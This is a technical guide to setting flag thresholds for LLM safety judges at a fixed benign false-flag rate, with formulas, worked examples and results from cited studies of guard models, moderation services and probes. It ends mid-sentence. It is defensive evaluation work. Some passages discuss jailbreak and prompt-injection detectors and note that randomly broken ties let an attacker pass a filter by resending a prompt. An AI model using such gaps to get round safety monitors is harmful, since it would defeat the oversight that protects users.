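# Setting flag thresholds for LLM safety judges at a fixed benign false-flag rate

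## Scores, flags and the false-flag budget

Companies that offer large language models (LLMs) to the public usually screen the traffic with a safety judge, a second system that reads the user's prompt, the model's response or both and estimates whether the text is harmful. Some judges are guard models, which developers train specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Others are commercial moderation services, general-purpose LLMs prompted for a verdict, or probes, which are small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activations. Many such systems are available, and *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 of them from 17 developers.

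A judge gives each item a score, a number that is higher when harm is more likely, though the scales differ a good deal from one judge to the next. The score alone blocks nothing. Somebody has to pick a threshold *t*, and the judge then flags every item whose score is at least *t*. Depending on the product, a flag may stop the message, trigger a refusal or put the item in a moderator's queue. Each decision has one of four outcomes:

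| | Harmful item | Benign item |
|---|---|---|
| Score at least *t* | true flag | false flag |
| Score below *t* | miss | correct pass |

Two rates summarise the table. The false-flag rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign items that the judge flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that the judge flags.

$$\text{false-flag rate}(t) = \frac{\text{benign items with score} \ge t}{\text{all benign items}} \qquad \text{recall}(t) = \frac{\text{harmful items with score} \ge t}{\text{all harmful items}}$$

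The false-flag rate is calculated only from benign items and recall only from harmful ones, so adding items of one class to a test set doesn't change the rate calculated from the other.

Raising the threshold can only lower these rates or leave them unchanged. If *t′* is higher than *t*, any item that scores at least *t′* also scores at least *t*, so the items flagged at *t′* are a subset of those flagged at *t*, while the denominators stay the same. On a finite set of items, each rate therefore moves in steps, staying flat between neighbouring scores and dropping only when the threshold passes an item's score. Evaluators should therefore count flags directly instead of interpolating. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recomputed the rates of 21 classifiers whose public implementation had interpolated between thresholds. For one classifier, the implementation gave a false-flag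 rate of 50 percent at a threshold of 0.5, while direct counting gave 1.5 percent (23 of 1,500 items).

Plotting recall against the false-flag rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold lies above every score and the judge flags nothing, and climbs to (1, 1), where the judge flags everything. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) supplies several points for one unmodified guard model, with the false-flag rate measured on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots:

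| False-flag rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on 105 harmful requests that the model had answered | .00 | .08 | .24 | .45 | .62 | .68 |
| Mean recall on external harmful sets | .05 | .34 | .44 | .53 | .62 | .65 |

Raising the allowed false-flag rate from 5 to 10 percent improves this guard's recall very little, but lowering it to 1 percent cuts recall on the first set by more than half.

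Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one. The area covers the whole range of false-flag rates, including rates nobody would accept, so it can be high even when the usable part of the curve is poor. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. On one family of attacks against Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4 percent of the attacks at a nominal 5 percent budget. When the measured false-flag rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, recall rose from 11.4 to 100 percent, because nearly all the attack prompts had scored in a narrow band just under the original threshold.

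The opposite problem also occurs, where the scores separate harmful from harmless cases well but the cut-off is badly placed. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) ran synthetic messages through a commercial text-safety service. A firm that the vendor had engaged commissioned the study. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, but its recommended action, which served as the flag, missed 14.4 percent of the harmful ones.

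### Why the false-flag rate comes first

An evaluator setting a single threshold can fix either the false-flag rate or recall, and has to accept the resulting value of the other. If neither is fixed and judges are ranked by recall, a judge that flags everything will rank first. Real products come close to this. In BELLS-O, the leader in jailbreak detection, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3 percent of attacks but also flagged 81.9 percent of benign requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, which its recall score doesn't show. Waibl and colleagues labelled those requests benign because they were testing for harmful intent, but a customer who wants to block the wrapping itself might count some of the flags as correct.

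Combining recall with precision, the share of flags that are right, does not solve the problem. The usual combination is F1, their harmonic mean. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks of agent safety, among them R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether stored records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The release they used has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7 percent) carry the label "unsafe". Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π, so

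$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \pi \cdot 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.690.$$

That score beat five of the 21 real models in the audit, which had F1 scores from 0.30 to 0.57 even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini had the lowest false-flag rate, at 3 percent of benign records, and its F1 was 0.702, slightly above the constant answer's. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 96 percent of benign records, but its published figures imply recall close to 1 and an F1 of roughly 0.70, so the two models have about the same F1 despite being at opposite ends of the false-flag range.

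F1 ignores correct passes and changes with the make-up of the test set. If 80 percent of the items are harmful, a judge that flags everything scores 0.89. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign items passed, gives that judge 0.5, the same as random guessing. But it weights a point of recall the same as a point of false flags, which suits few deployments. Setting a budget, the highest false-flag rate the evaluator will accept, first limits the harm to benign users. The evaluator can then reasonably maximise recall within the budget, which a judge that flags everything would exceed.

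### What the budget means when harm is rare

When most traffic is benign, even a 5 percent false-flag rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1 percent are harmful. A judge with a 5 percent false-flag rate and 80 percent recall flags 80 of the 100 harmful prompts and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. A moderator would then have 575 prompts to review, about 14 percent of them harmful.

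In general, with π now the share of harmful items in the traffic (the prevalence),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-flag rate}}.$$

Keeping recall at 80 percent, the formula gives these shares of correct flags:

| Prevalence of harm | 5% false-flag rate | 1% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
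| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% |

Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions affecting ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. Large changes in the detection rate hardly affected these results, because benign records so outnumber intrusive ones. Axelsson also expected that if most alarms were false, the security officer would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough for one person to check in principle.

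Most test sets hide the effect because they contain similar numbers of harmful and benign items. On SITO's balanced English set for social engineering, 95.7 percent of the service's flags were right. Tuzhykov calculated that, at the same recall (92.5 percent) and false-flag rate (4.3 percent), precision would be about 18 percent if 1 percent of messages were harmful. At that prevalence, precision ranged from 18 to 36 percent across the three categories with any false flags. The service would probably do better on ordinary chat, since SITO's harmless messages are designed to resemble harmful ones. The 1 percent prevalence is an assumption, and a platform that does not know its own prevalence should try several values.

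### Five percent or one percent

The 5 percent budget is mostly a convention for comparing judges. Tehabsim and colleagues use it because earlier evaluations of jailbreak detectors did, and they add 1 percent as the stricter setting for deployment. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) gives recall at 1, 5 and 10 percent. The convention is reasonable because most judges catch enough at 5 percent to be told apart, whereas at 1 percent many have recall near zero on the harder attacks. A 5 percent budget is also easier to measure, because it allows ten false flags on 200 benign items, while 1 percent allows two.

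Harmful inputs are rare in deployment, which favors a low false-flag rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads), reports recall at a 1 percent false-flag rate because a detector that screens every tool output processes far more benign outputs than injected ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares classifier systems by the share of production traffic they refused in the first week after deployment. If nearly all of that traffic is benign, as one would expect, the refusal rate is close to the false-flag rate.

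A stricter false-flag budget lets more harmful prompts through. If the guard model from the ROC table above ran in the invented service with the recall it had on the 105 answered requests, it would produce 62 true flags and 495 false ones at 5 percent, and 24 true flags and 99 false ones at 1 percent. The stricter budget would avoid 396 false flags but miss 38 more harmful prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag does and what the harm is. A looser budget is more acceptable when a flag silently sends the item to a slower, better judge than when it blocks a paying customer.

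The false-flag budget can also change which judge looks best. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 74.2 percent of attacks at a 5 percent budget, averaged over twelve attack families, while a simple linear probe caught 68.3 percent. At a 1 percent budget, MTK fell to 17.4 percent and the probe to 41.6 percent. No detector that reads model internals averaged higher than 41.6 percent at that budget on any of the four models tested. A comparison at 5 percent is therefore weak evidence about a deployment at 1 percent, and anyone with enough benign items should compare judges at both.

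### A threshold is not a probability

Many judges return scores between 0 and 1, but a score above 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the content is more likely harmful than not. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, describes 0.5 as the common threshold but found it a poor choice for two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, whose F1 peaked at thresholds around 0.1. Neither 0.5 nor a threshold of 0.1 chosen for its F1 guarantees a particular false-flag rate.

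Probability calibration adjusts a judge's scores so that, for example, 80 percent of the items scoring 0.8 are harmful. This is a separate task from choosing a threshold, and a well-calibrated judge can still exceed its false-flag budget. For example, a hypothetical judge gives 500 items a score of 0.6, of which 300 are harmful, and another 500 items a score of 0.1, of which 50 are harmful. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags 200 of the 650 benign items, a false-flag rate of 31 percent.

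A judge does not need calibrated probabilities to meet a false-flag budget. Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and rescaling the threshold the same way keeps the flagged items the same. The false-flag rate depends only on where benign scores fall relative to the threshold, so the calibration set used to choose the threshold needs only benign items.

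### The steps in order

An evaluator should fix the false-flag budget before looking at recall, and should set the threshold on different items from those used to test it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* chose its 1 percent threshold on the same benign items it then evaluated, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since in deployment the threshold has to be chosen in advance.

1. Write down what counts as harmful and what counts as benign, and check that a higher score means more harm.
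2. Set the budget, for instance 5 percent for a comparison of judges or 1 percent for a live filter.
3. Collect benign items that resemble the traffic the judge will see. Put some in the calibration set and hold back the rest for testing, together with the harmful items.
4. Run the judge on the calibration set and keep the raw scores.
5. Find the thresholds whose false-flag rate on the calibration set is within the budget, and normally take the lowest.
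6. Freeze that threshold and run the judge on the test items. The benign ones give the realised false-flag rate, the harmful ones give recall.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every other judge, each with its own threshold, and again whenever the judge or the traffic changes.

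## What scores different judges produce

To run at a 5 percent benign false-flag rate, a judge needs scores fine enough to separate the highest-scoring 5 percent of benign items from the rest. Some judges return a number with many decimal places, others pick one of a few levels, and some return only a verdict.

A judge can flag items within the budget only if at most 5 percent of the benign calibration items get the highest score it can give. If more do, even flagging only that score exceeds the budget, so the only feasible choice is to flag nothing. A judge that meets this condition may still catch little harm within the budget.

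| Kind of score | What 0.5 means | Distinct values | Can it meet a 5% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label "unsafe" | Both labels are equally likely | Very many, unless scores saturate | Usually |
| Category score from a moderation service | Middling confidence in one category | Very many | Usually |
| Severity level | Nothing | A handful | Only if few benign items reach the top level |
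| Number written by an LLM | Whatever the prompt defines | At most 11 (0–10) or 101 (0–100) | Often, but with coarse steps |
| Probe output | The boundary fitted in training | Very many | Nearly always |
| Bare verdict | Nothing | Two | Only if the judge's own rate is low enough |
| Share of *n* repeated verdicts | Half the verdicts were "unsafe" | At most *n* + 1 | Sometimes |

### Label probabilities

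Most guard models are LLMs that answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before an LLM writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. An evaluator can read the logits of the two labels at the point where the verdict belongs, without waiting for the model to write anything. If a label is longer than one token, its first token will do, provided that the two labels start differently. Writing $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ for that of "safe", the softmax function turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

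$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_u - z_s.$$

The score *p* depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds and ranks items exactly as *p* does. A difference of 3 gives a score of about 0.95, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. A judge that writes the more likely label therefore uses a threshold of 0.5.

Guard models differ widely in what they flag at a threshold of 0.5. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave several guard models a single space as a prompt. WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5 percent, but Aegis-Guard-Defensive put it at 29.4 percent, so it would flag the blank prompt.

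The formula also ignores every token except the two labels. If a model is likely to answer "I cannot assess this", the labels may share little of the total probability, and the score then describes an answer the model would rarely give. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested one general-purpose LLM, Qwen-32B, on four safety benchmarks and found that the two labels together held at least 95 percent of the probability in every case. The check takes little compute and is worth repeating for any judge not trained to use the labels.

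### Saturated scores

Label probabilities can take millions of values, but many guards produce scores that are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues documented this in 2024 across nine guard models and 12 benchmarks. For Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, most predictions on a set of test prompts had a confidence between 90 and 100 percent. Liu and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Even the best-calibrated guards averaged 14.4 percent on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 percent on responses (MD-Judge).

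Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which divides the log-odds by the same constant. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on an empty input. With two labels, this shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. These corrections reduced the error for some guards and increased it for others. Neither changes the order of the items, so neither affects how much harm a guard can catch at a fixed false-flag rate.

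Overconfidence does harm when it destroys the ranking among the highest scores, and later work has measured that loss. Chegini and colleagues tested fine-tuned guards, general-purpose LLMs and reasoning models on safety classification and on hallucination detection (deciding whether an answer is faithful to its source text). Each model gave its label immediately in one mode and wrote out its reasoning first in the other. In both modes, the researchers supplied the opening of the answer field and read the label logits there, so the modes differed only in whether reasoning came before the label.

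These are some of their results for a Llama-3-8B guard that they had fine-tuned for safety, running with reasoning:

| Benchmark | False-flag rate at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | Recall at 1% budget | Recall at 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7% | 88.4% | 27.3% | 74.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.8% | 95.2% | 19.0% | 55.0% |
| XSTest responses | 17.9% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| HarmBench responses | 44.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
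| Average of nine benchmarks | 15.3% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 46.0% |

The default threshold exceeded a 5 percent false-flag budget on all nine benchmarks, including ToxicChat, which had the lowest false-flag rate. Tightening the threshold to meet the budget worked on ToxicChat but not on XSTest, where recall fell from 97.4 to 2.6 percent. More than 5 percent of the benign XSTest responses must have scored at least as high as almost all the harmful ones. The tightened thresholds were also fitted to each benchmark separately, which would not be possible in deployment.

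Without reasoning, the same guard was less accurate overall (76.9 percent, against 80.6 percent with reasoning) but caught 40.0 percent of harmful items at a 1 percent false-flag rate, nearly three times as many as with reasoning. The gap narrowed at 3 and 5 percent. To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score at that point. For one harmless request, a script for a short video about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9 percent at the start of the reasoning to 99 percent at the end. The average score for benign items that models wrongly flagged rose in the same way. Because reasoning made the models confident in these errors, a high threshold can't remove them.

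Reasoning can also raise the share of bad answers a judge catches at a low false-flag rate. On CovidQA, a hallucination benchmark, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6 percent of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6 percent without it, both at a 1 percent false-flag rate. The model made few false flags on this benchmark to begin with. An evaluator who can run a judge in both modes should measure both at the chosen false-flag rate.

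Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard for text and images that reasons before its verdict. It scored 99.8 percent of items at zero or one, and at a 1 percent false-flag budget it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na was presenting a competing guard that doesn't reason, ResponseGuard, but the result agrees with the pattern Chegini and colleagues found in other models.

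Saturated scores can leave a judge with no useful threshold within the false-flag budget. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 benign items score exactly 1 and the other 920 score exactly 0. The only possible false-flag rates are then 0, 8 and 100 percent. At a 5 percent budget, the judge can flag nothing, even if it gives every harmful item a 1.

Some scores saturate only because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, log-odds of 18 and 25 both become a probability of exactly 1. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Na ran the experiments, so do log-odds of 7 and 15. Saving the log-odds instead of the probability keeps such items apart and requires no extra computation. Log-odds can still tie when the model computes its logits at low precision, and saving them doesn't help where benign items have higher log-odds than harmful ones. In the plots of Chegini and colleagues, which use log-odds, reasoning still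 pushed more benign items past the 1 percent threshold.

### Category scores from moderation services

A moderation service usually scores each kind of harm separately. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free service, lists 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. For each category, the service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, which the guide defines as the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. In the guide's example, the service flags a frame from a war film for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38.

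The meaning of a 0.5 score is less clear. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, describes the scores as calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content matches the category. An older description, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned against interpreting the scores as probabilities. The current guide describes them only in terms of confidence and does not give the cut-offs for flagging. A user in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, infers that the cut-offs are not 0.5 and may differ by category.

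An evaluator can ignore the question and set a threshold on the scores directly. The scores have many decimal places (the war-film frame gets 0.00000023 for sexual content), so steps are rarely a problem. The evaluator does need to combine the 13 scores into one, and the simplest way is to take the highest score among the categories that matter to the application. Giving each category its own 5 percent threshold would exceed the target false-flag rate. Together, the 13 thresholds could flag up to 65 percent of benign items, or about 49 percent if the categories' errors were independent.

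The highest category score is a crude summary because some categories are more reliable than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports per-category areas under the precision-recall curve for text, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like the AUROC, these areas don't give recall at a particular false-flag rate.

A service's scores can also change without any action by the customer. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on category scores "may need recalibration over time". The name omni-moderation-latest refers to the current model, but OpenAI's *Moderations* reference also lists a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Requesting the dated model and recording its name beside the threshold should protect against an unnoticed model change for as long as OpenAI offers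 that version.

Two details of OpenAI's moderation service can corrupt a calibration set. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the categories that support only text, because the service did not assess it for those harms. When the service moderates a conversation as part of generating a response, a failed check returns an error instead of scores. Code that stores the error as 0 will count it as a benign pass and make the false-flag rate look too low.

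### Severity levels and written ratings

Some services return an ordered level, for example from 0 (none) to 3 (high). A level expresses how serious the content is, so it can't be read as a probability, and 0.5 has no meaning on the scale. The evaluator has very few thresholds to choose from. Suppose, in an invented case, that 1,000 benign items receive these levels:

| Level | Benign items | False-flag rate if flagging starts here |
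|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 12% |
| 2 | 24 | 3% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6% |

With a 5 percent limit on benign false flags, flagging has to start at level 2. The judge then flags 3 percent of benign cases, and no other threshold gets it closer to 5 percent without exceeding the limit. Another judge with more closely spaced thresholds could get closer, which gives it an advantage when the two are compared at a nominal 5 percent.

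Converting a service's continuous scores into levels loses information. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) did this for 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels of severity. The researchers took the higher of two OpenAI self-harm scores for each post and divided the scores into levels at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, thresholds they chose by eye. The average F1 over the four levels was only 0.377, because scores for neighbouring levels overlapped heavily. A weighted mix of three self-harm scores raised it to 0.395, but still put 69 of the 123 posts from the second-highest level into the highest.

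The scores were better at separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones, with an F1 of 0.850 for the simple cuts and 0.860 for the mix. However, 335 of the posts belong to the upper levels, so calling every post high-risk would give an F1 of 0.787. The collection contains no ordinary posts unrelated to suicide, so Krishnan and colleagues don't present 0.860 as a detection result, and the collection can't be used to estimate a false-flag rate for general traffic.

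A prompted LLM can produce a finer scale if the prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The scores and the meaning of the midpoint depend on the prompt's wording, so the prompt has to stay fixed once the threshold is set. Chegini and colleagues asked for a verdict together with a confidence from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct. The obvious way to convert that confidence into a harm score is to keep the number for an "unsafe" verdict and subtract it from 100 for a "safe" one, so "safe, 92" becomes 8. But under that rule "unsafe, 15" scores 15 while "safe, 80" scores 20, so the item that the judge called unsafe ranks lower. Evaluators can avoid this by placing every "unsafe" verdict above every "safe" one and using the confidence only to order items within each group.

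Written numbers did worse than label probabilities in the same study. With QwQ-32B as the judge, average recall over the nine safety benchmarks at a 1 percent budget was:

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine benchmarks. On XSTest, the label probability caught 94.9 percent of the harmful responses, while stated confidence caught none. The two scores ranked items similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the written numbers were too coarse to allow a fine enough threshold. If more than 1 percent of benign items share the top rating, the judge fails the check at the start of this section.

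The advantage of label probabilities over stated confidence nearly disappeared when the model reasoned first. Stated confidence did better on three benchmarks, most clearly on OpenAI Moderation, where its recall was 29.0 percent against 6.7. It is a reasonable fallback when the provider doesn't expose token probabilities. Ties would probably be less of a problem for it at a 5 percent false-flag budget than at the 1 percent used in the test, because larger groups of tied items fit within the budget.

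### Probe outputs

A linear probe multiplies each of an LLM's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The S-shaped function in the formula for *p* then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 marks the boundary that best fitted the training data, and that boundary shifts if the share of harmful items in the training set changes. Because the scores are continuous, there is nearly always a threshold that flags 5 percent of benign items. As with label probabilities, it's safer to store the sum than the converted score.

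ResponseGuard works similarly, but Na also fine-tuned the underlying model. It condenses the request, the response and any image into one internal vector, then compares this with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. The difference in similarity gives log-odds between −10 and 10. The resulting probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with a calibration error of 4.3 percent. Na reports that the guard returned a verdict in 68 milliseconds, while the reasoning guard needed about 10 seconds.

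ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a response after every sentence as the LLM writes it. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0 percent of harmful responses before they were complete, but also interrupted 28.5 percent of benign ones. A benign response is interrupted if any check crosses the threshold, so its effective score is the highest score that any partial version receives. An evaluator who calibrates only on finished responses will therefore set the threshold too low for this use.

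### Judges that return only a verdict

A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single operating point, so the evaluator should report the judge's false-flag rate and recall together, without describing the result as recall at a 5 percent false-flag rate. A judge that flags 12 percent of benign items exceeds the 5 percent limit, while one that flags 3 percent is within it but can't be loosened to flag more items.

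The second judge would meet the budget on average if some of its flags were discarded at random. Keeping 5 of every 12 flags reduces the false-flag rate from 12 to 5 percent, but it also cuts recall from 80 to 33 percent. Few operators would want to ignore flags at random, though the calculation shows how much recall a judge loses when its flags can't be ranked.

Repeated sampling can sometimes produce a ranking of items. The evaluator runs the judge *n* times on each item, with the sampling temperature above zero so that its answers can vary, and uses the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. Ten runs give at most 11 distinct scores.

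Consider an invented judge that never flags 90 percent of benign items, flags another 6 percent of them with probability 0.3 on each run, and flags the last 4 percent with probability 0.95. A single run has a false-flag rate of 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 5.6 percent. With ten runs, the rates are:

| "Unsafe" verdicts required | False-flag rate |
|---|---|
| At least 4 of 10 | 6.1% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 4.9% |
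| All 10 | 2.4% |

Requiring five flag verdicts out of ten runs meets a 5 percent false-flag budget. No threshold meets a 1 percent budget, because the judge wrongly flags the benign items in the last group too consistently. Using the threshold in deployment would also require ten runs per item, since the share of flags across five runs has a different distribution.

Reasoning judges may vary too little for the method to help much. When Na resampled GuardReasoner-VL-3B's reasoning five times per item, two runs on the same item disagreed in only 2.5 percent of text cases and 7.8 percent of image cases. If an item has probability *q* of an "unsafe" verdict, two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half. A 2.5 percent average could therefore come from 5 percent of items having an even chance of either verdict while the rest never change. Before running the judge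 repeatedly on a whole calibration set, an evaluator can do so on a few hundred benign items and count how many are flagged every time. If the share of always-flagged items exceeds the false-flag budget, more runs are unlikely to bring the judge within it.

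## Choosing the lowest threshold within the budget

A judge with reasonably fine scores usually has many feasible thresholds, meaning thresholds that keep its false-flag rate on the calibration set within the budget. The evaluator should normally take the lowest:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{false-flag rate}(t) \le 0.05\,\}$$

Taking the highest can look like the cautious choice, but it can cost a judge most of its recall.

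### Why the lowest threshold catches the most harm

Raising a threshold never adds flags, so every threshold above *t\**, the lowest feasible one, is also feasible.

A judge at *t\** flags every harmful item it would flag at any higher feasible threshold, and perhaps others, so no feasible threshold has higher recall than *t\**.

The argument holds for any collection of harmful items, including attacks that nobody has written yet, so the evaluator can choose *t\** from benign items alone. Whether the 5 percent rate will hold on new benign items depends on the size and make-up of the calibration set.

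The highest feasible threshold, by contrast, is useless. A threshold above every score meets any false-flag budget, however bad the judge, because it flags nothing. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, note that such a threshold "would trivially satisfy both caps" they set on false alarms.

The "strictest" threshold could mean the lowest, which lets the least harm through, or the highest, which produces the fewest false flags. A written protocol should say "lowest" or "highest" and state whether higher scores mean more harm.

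### Finding the threshold

The search takes a few lines:

```
allowed = floor(5 * n_benign / 100)
candidates = all distinct calibration scores, from low to high,
             then one value above the highest

for t in candidates:
    flags = number of benign items with score >= t
    if flags <= allowed:
        return t
```

Counting whole flags avoids rounding errors. With 200 benign items the budget allows 10 false flags, and with 210 it still allows 10, because 11 would be 5.2 percent. If the search returns the last candidate, the judge can't flag anything within the budget.

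When scores have many decimal places, a shortcut is to sort the benign scores from high to low and, if the budget allows 10 flags, set the threshold just above the 11th. Mathematically, there is no lowest feasible threshold, because a threshold at the 11th score fails and any threshold above it passes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* therefore uses the next number above the 11th score that the computer can represent. Any other threshold between the 11th and 10th scores would give the same calibration result but might treat new items differently, which matters most when the calibration set is small.

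### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, judge A rates each item from 0 to 10. The evaluator has 200 benign items for calibration and 100 harmful ones for measuring recall.

| Threshold | Benign items flagged | False-flag rate | Recall | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 9% | 80% or more | No |
| 5 | 12 | 6% | 80% | No |
| 6 | 7 | 3.5% | 71% | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | 2% | 60% | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 1% | 41% | Yes |
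| 9 | 1 | 0.5% | 22% | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 9% | Yes |

The lowest feasible threshold is 6, where judge A catches 71 percent of the harmful items. At 10, the highest score on the scale, it catches 9 percent. Choosing 10 instead of 6 would let 62 more harmful items through to avoid seven false flags that the evaluator had already agreed to accept.

With scores this coarse, the exact wording of the budget matters too. A threshold of 8 has a false-flag rate of exactly 1 percent, so a budget of "at most 1 percent" allows it, and recall is 41 percent. A budget of "under 1 percent" requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall to 22 percent.

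### Budget lost to ties

Judge A flags only 3.5 percent of benign items, although the budget allows 5 percent. Five benign and nine harmful items score exactly 5, so a threshold has to flag all 14 or none of them.

The evaluator could use up the budget on average by flagging everything from 6 upwards and a random 60 percent of the items that score exactly 5. The share is 60 percent because three false flags remain and five benign items are tied:

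$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{7 + 0.6 \times 5}{200} = 5\%, \qquad \text{expected recall} = \frac{71 + 0.6 \times 9}{100} = 76.4\%.$$

This point lies on the straight line between judge A's ROC points for thresholds 5 and 6, so software that interpolates the curve will report 76.4 percent recall at a 5 percent false-flag rate, although no fixed threshold achieves both. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors of AI-written text on social media posts about disasters, uses interpolated recall only to describe how well the scores separate the classes. Its operational result is the recall and false-flag rate of a threshold fixed in advance.

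Random flagging in live use lets an attacker succeed by resending a prompt. A prompt that scores 5 has a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once in three tries. The 5 percent false-flag rate is also only an average, and about a third of random draws on judge A's calibration set would flag more than 10 benign items. If a finer score is available, such as the judge's log-odds, it is a better way to break the tie. The evaluator can rank the items that score 5 by this finer score and flag from the top until the budget runs out.

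Ties can also leave the whole budget unused. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* calibrated a classifier that flags an email agent's reply if its wording overlaps too much with the records the agent retrieved. The rule allowed three false flags on 192 benign replies and put the threshold just above the fourth-highest score. It produced no false flags for either of the two models that wrote the replies, which is possible only if at least the four highest benign scores were equal. Half of the benign tasks had asked for a word-for-word quotation or the reuse of a template, which probably gave many replies close to the maximum possible overlap with their sources.

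### The rule in published protocols

*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) compares four detectors of AI-generated music, with each detector's threshold chosen on 166 calibration tracks, 45 of them real. Oh considered the observed scores that gave a false-flag rate of at most 5 percent and chose the one with the highest recall, breaking ties toward the lower score. By the proof above, this rule always selects the lowest observed score that meets the 5 percent limit.

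*CrisisFake* also maximises recall within the budget, but breaks ties by taking the first threshold returned by the Python library scikit-learn. The library lists thresholds from high to low, so if no harmful calibration item scores between two feasible thresholds, this method takes the higher one. Both have the same recall on the calibration set, and the higher one may have fewer false flags there. But a new harmful item could score between them, and only the lower threshold would catch it. The library function also needs harmful items to calculate recall, so counting false flags directly is simpler when the calibration set is all benign.

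Qian and colleagues write the rule as a minimum with two limits. Their monitor watches a stream of jailbreak prompts and raises an alarm when none of the attack methods it knows explains the recent ones. It can raise a false alarm on a stream from one known method, or on a stream that switches from one known method to another. Their threshold is

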